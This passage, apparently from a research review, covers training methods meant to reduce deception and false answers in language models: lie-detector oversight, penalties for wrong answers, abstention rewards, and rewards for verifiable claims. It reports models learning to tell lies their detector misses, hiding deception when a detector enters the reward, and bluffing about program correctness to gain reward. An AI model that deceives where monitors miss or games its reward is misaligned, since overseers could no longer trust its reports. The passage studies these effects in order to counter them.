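The method could have worked better or worse on larger models. Lies are easier to detect from larger models' activations, but their reward models might also learn more about the lies that the detector misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training so that each model moved about equally far from its reference model.

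At a detection rate of 99%, uncaught lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was statistically robust at detection rates of at least 80%, even when the largest model, which had few runs, was excluded. The decline across Qwen models was similar but noisier, and it was significant at detection rates of 90% and 99%.

To compare all the models on the same scale, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as uncaught if the detector scored it below 0.999. The detector used in training at the 99% detection rate had a less strict threshold, so it would have flagged some of the lies included in the 14%. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with a human on 86% of a sample of 50. Errors of that size could noticeably change the rates for individual models.

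Larger reward models learned the labels' preference for uncaught lies more accurately when detection was 80% or lower. Trained models were more deceptive when their reward model preferred uncaught lies more strongly and when their reference model had told such lies more often. These two factors were usually about equally predictive. Larger reference models told fewer uncaught lies, which helps explain the favourable overall trend. The improvement with size may therefore come largely from a more honest starting point, so it isn't good evidence that larger models respond more strongly to the penalty.

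Both experiments kept the detector out of the reward itself. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a deception detector directly into reinforcement learning can lead models to hide their deception, though enough KL regularization or a suitably weighted penalty prevents this.

### Penalising every flagged answer

Sending every flagged answer to an expert is expensive. Both teams also tried a variant called SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of -1, whether or not it is true. This would save 48,600 expert labels in a typical run of the first experiment. The variant is also closer to the plain training penalty considered earlier, because the trainer acts on the flag alone.

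The variant treats a wrongly flagged honest answer like a caught lie, so false alarms lower the reward for honesty. With the expert, such an answer kept its reward of 1 and only wasted the expert's time. The deterrent in the variant is roughly (p - f)F. This slightly understates it, because a flag lowers the reward for a lie by 3 and the reward for an honest answer by only 2.

False alarms were rare when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on the same kind of data as the model. They were much more common when the detector was trained on MASK, which contains conversations that pressure an assistant to deceive, or on TrueFalseFacts, which contains simple true and false statements. In a summary of the work, Hollinsworth and colleagues report false alarm rates at a detection rate of 90%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these rates and the rewards, on the assumption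 that flags on the two answers in a pair are independent.

| Model and detector training data | False alarm rate f | Deterrent (p - f)F | Labels favouring the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same data | 0.3% | 0.90F | 82% |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 0.86F | 81% |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 0.76F | 77% |
| Qwen, same data | 1.9% | 0.88F | 81% |
| Qwen, MASK, lower end of range | 43% | 0.47F | 66% |
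| Qwen, MASK, upper end of range | 67% | 0.23F | 58% |

By the bottom row of the table, the deterrent has fallen by about three quarters. The labels still favour the truth, but a modest change in the model's lies could reverse that.

In practice the variant did about as well as the full method. At detection rates of 90% or more, both left uncaught lies in roughly 10 to 20% of answers. The variant remained effective even for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose detector, trained on MASK, flagged up to about half of honest answers at 99% detection. This is compatible with the formula. With p = 0.99 and f = 0.5, nearly half of the deterrent remains, and about 69% of labels would favour the truth.

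Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs still give reason for caution about this variant. Deception rose again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms became common, and one model trained at a 95% detection rate lied far more than expected. For Qwen, the false alarm rate of the transferred detectors approached 100% at the highest detection rates, so the penalty would barely deter lying.

A trainer must also measure how often the detector raises false alarms on answers from the model being trained. At high detection rates, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the detector on the Llama model's own answers reduced these false alarms.

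### Penalties on wrong answers

When a trainer has reference answers, a checker can catch nearly every false answer, including honest mistakes. The usual design is the abstention rule discussed earlier, which penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty at 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

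They compared this with a reward of 1 for a right answer and -1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, for models that could consult retrieved documents. (Abstention is what remains after right and false answers.)

| Model and training | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
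| Llama, abstention penalised | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, abstention not penalised | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, abstention penalised | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, abstention not penalised | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Exempting abstention from the penalty reduced Llama's false claims by 29 percentage points and its accuracy by 8 points. Of the questions Llama chose to answer, it got 70% right, compared with 52% under the reward without this exemption and 41% before training.

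The model withheld wrong answers less reliably in some tests than in others. On the hardest of the four sets, without retrieved documents, only about a third of the answers it still gave were right, well below the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that training with penalties did little to make answers about obscure facts more reliable.

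Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, using Llama with retrieved documents on one of the four datasets. This changes how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
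| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising this reward from -0.5 to 0 replaced answers with abstentions, and most of the replaced answers were false. Raising it to 0.5 cut right answers by 6.1 points and false ones by 3.6. About 63% of the answers lost in this second step would have been right, a share between the two confidence thresholds, as the theory predicts.

### Larger penalties for wrong answers

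Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty itself. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a larger penalty could have a larger effect. Their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems show a steady trade-off. (Some entries follow from the others by arithmetic.)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
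|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 almost halved the errors and lost very few right answers. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 percentage points but reduced right answers by about 25 points, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model trained at 10 scores 0.35 per question, compared with 0.25 for the model trained at 1 and -0.25 for the model trained without a penalty.

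On logic puzzles, a smaller Qwen model made errors about 15% of the time without a penalty and less than 2% with a penalty of 1, 2 or 5. Most of its abstentions were on the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. A penalty of 10 also seemed far too high early in training, when abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97%, but the rate then fell to about 10% as the model learned which ones it could solve.

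Stating a penalty in the prompt did much less than training with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (since superseded), that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. One model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated did so only weakly. This supports the earlier point that a penalty works through habits formed in training.

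### Rewards for honest claims that pass a check

A trainer can also encourage honesty by rewarding true claims that a checker can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that judge whether a computer program is correct in *Honesty Is a Race*. A model can say that the program has a bug and give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can test. If the model says that the program is correct, it receives a reward of b without any check, even if it is bluffing about a faulty program.

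Let r be the reward for a confirmed bug and s the probability that the model's evidence passes the check. Honesty about faulty programs should survive when

sr > b.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, on logic problems with the same structure, and on school mathematics, where answering "I don't know" earned the certain reward. When they measured s before training, most runs clearly below the threshold ended with honesty at 20% or less, and no run above it did.

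Just below the threshold, whether honesty survived depended on what the checker rewarded. The experiments compared a real check with a lottery that rewarded honest claims at random, at the model's initial success rate, so both gave the same average reward at the start. On one logic task, with sr at 95% of b, honesty collapsed in all four runs with the lottery. In all four runs with the real check, it fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Only the real check rewards better evidence, so training with it raised s until honesty earned more reward than lying.

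Here, training raised the success rate of honest claims, whereas with the lie detector it lowered the detection rate for the lies that the model told and so increased the average reward for lying. In both cases, the average reward at the start was a poor predictor of which behaviour would earn more by the end.

The change can also outlast the reward that produced it. On a harder logic task, three runs that began with a generous reward for honesty stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was cut to 92% of the original threshold. When the same model trained at that lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps. Training had raised s by the time of the cut, so a smaller reward could sustain honesty.

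Too large a reward for a true claim can lead a model to make the same claim when it is false. When sr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs. They called the rest faulty, although there could be no valid evidence of a fault. Both models would have scored as very honest on a test that included only faulty programs.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether a model that bluffed still had the right answer. On one logic task where honesty collapsed, a simple classifier fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the truth from the model's activations. The false answers were therefore not just a loss of knowledge. A wrong-answer rate alone can't show this. (All of these models were small, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer.)

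### How often models lie and how far they exaggerate

These experiments measure how often a model makes a false claim, not how far the claim is from the truth, so they can't show whether inflation approaches b/k or whether it shrinks as the penalty grows. Their penalties are also flat, so even measuring the size of the inflation would test the flat-penalty model, not Kartik's.

Some of the lies in Cundy and Gleave's data have a measurable size. In one example, new irrigation equipment improved efficiency by 10%, but the deceptive answer claims almost 50%. A claim of 15% would have received the same reward as the larger claim if both were caught or if both went undetected.
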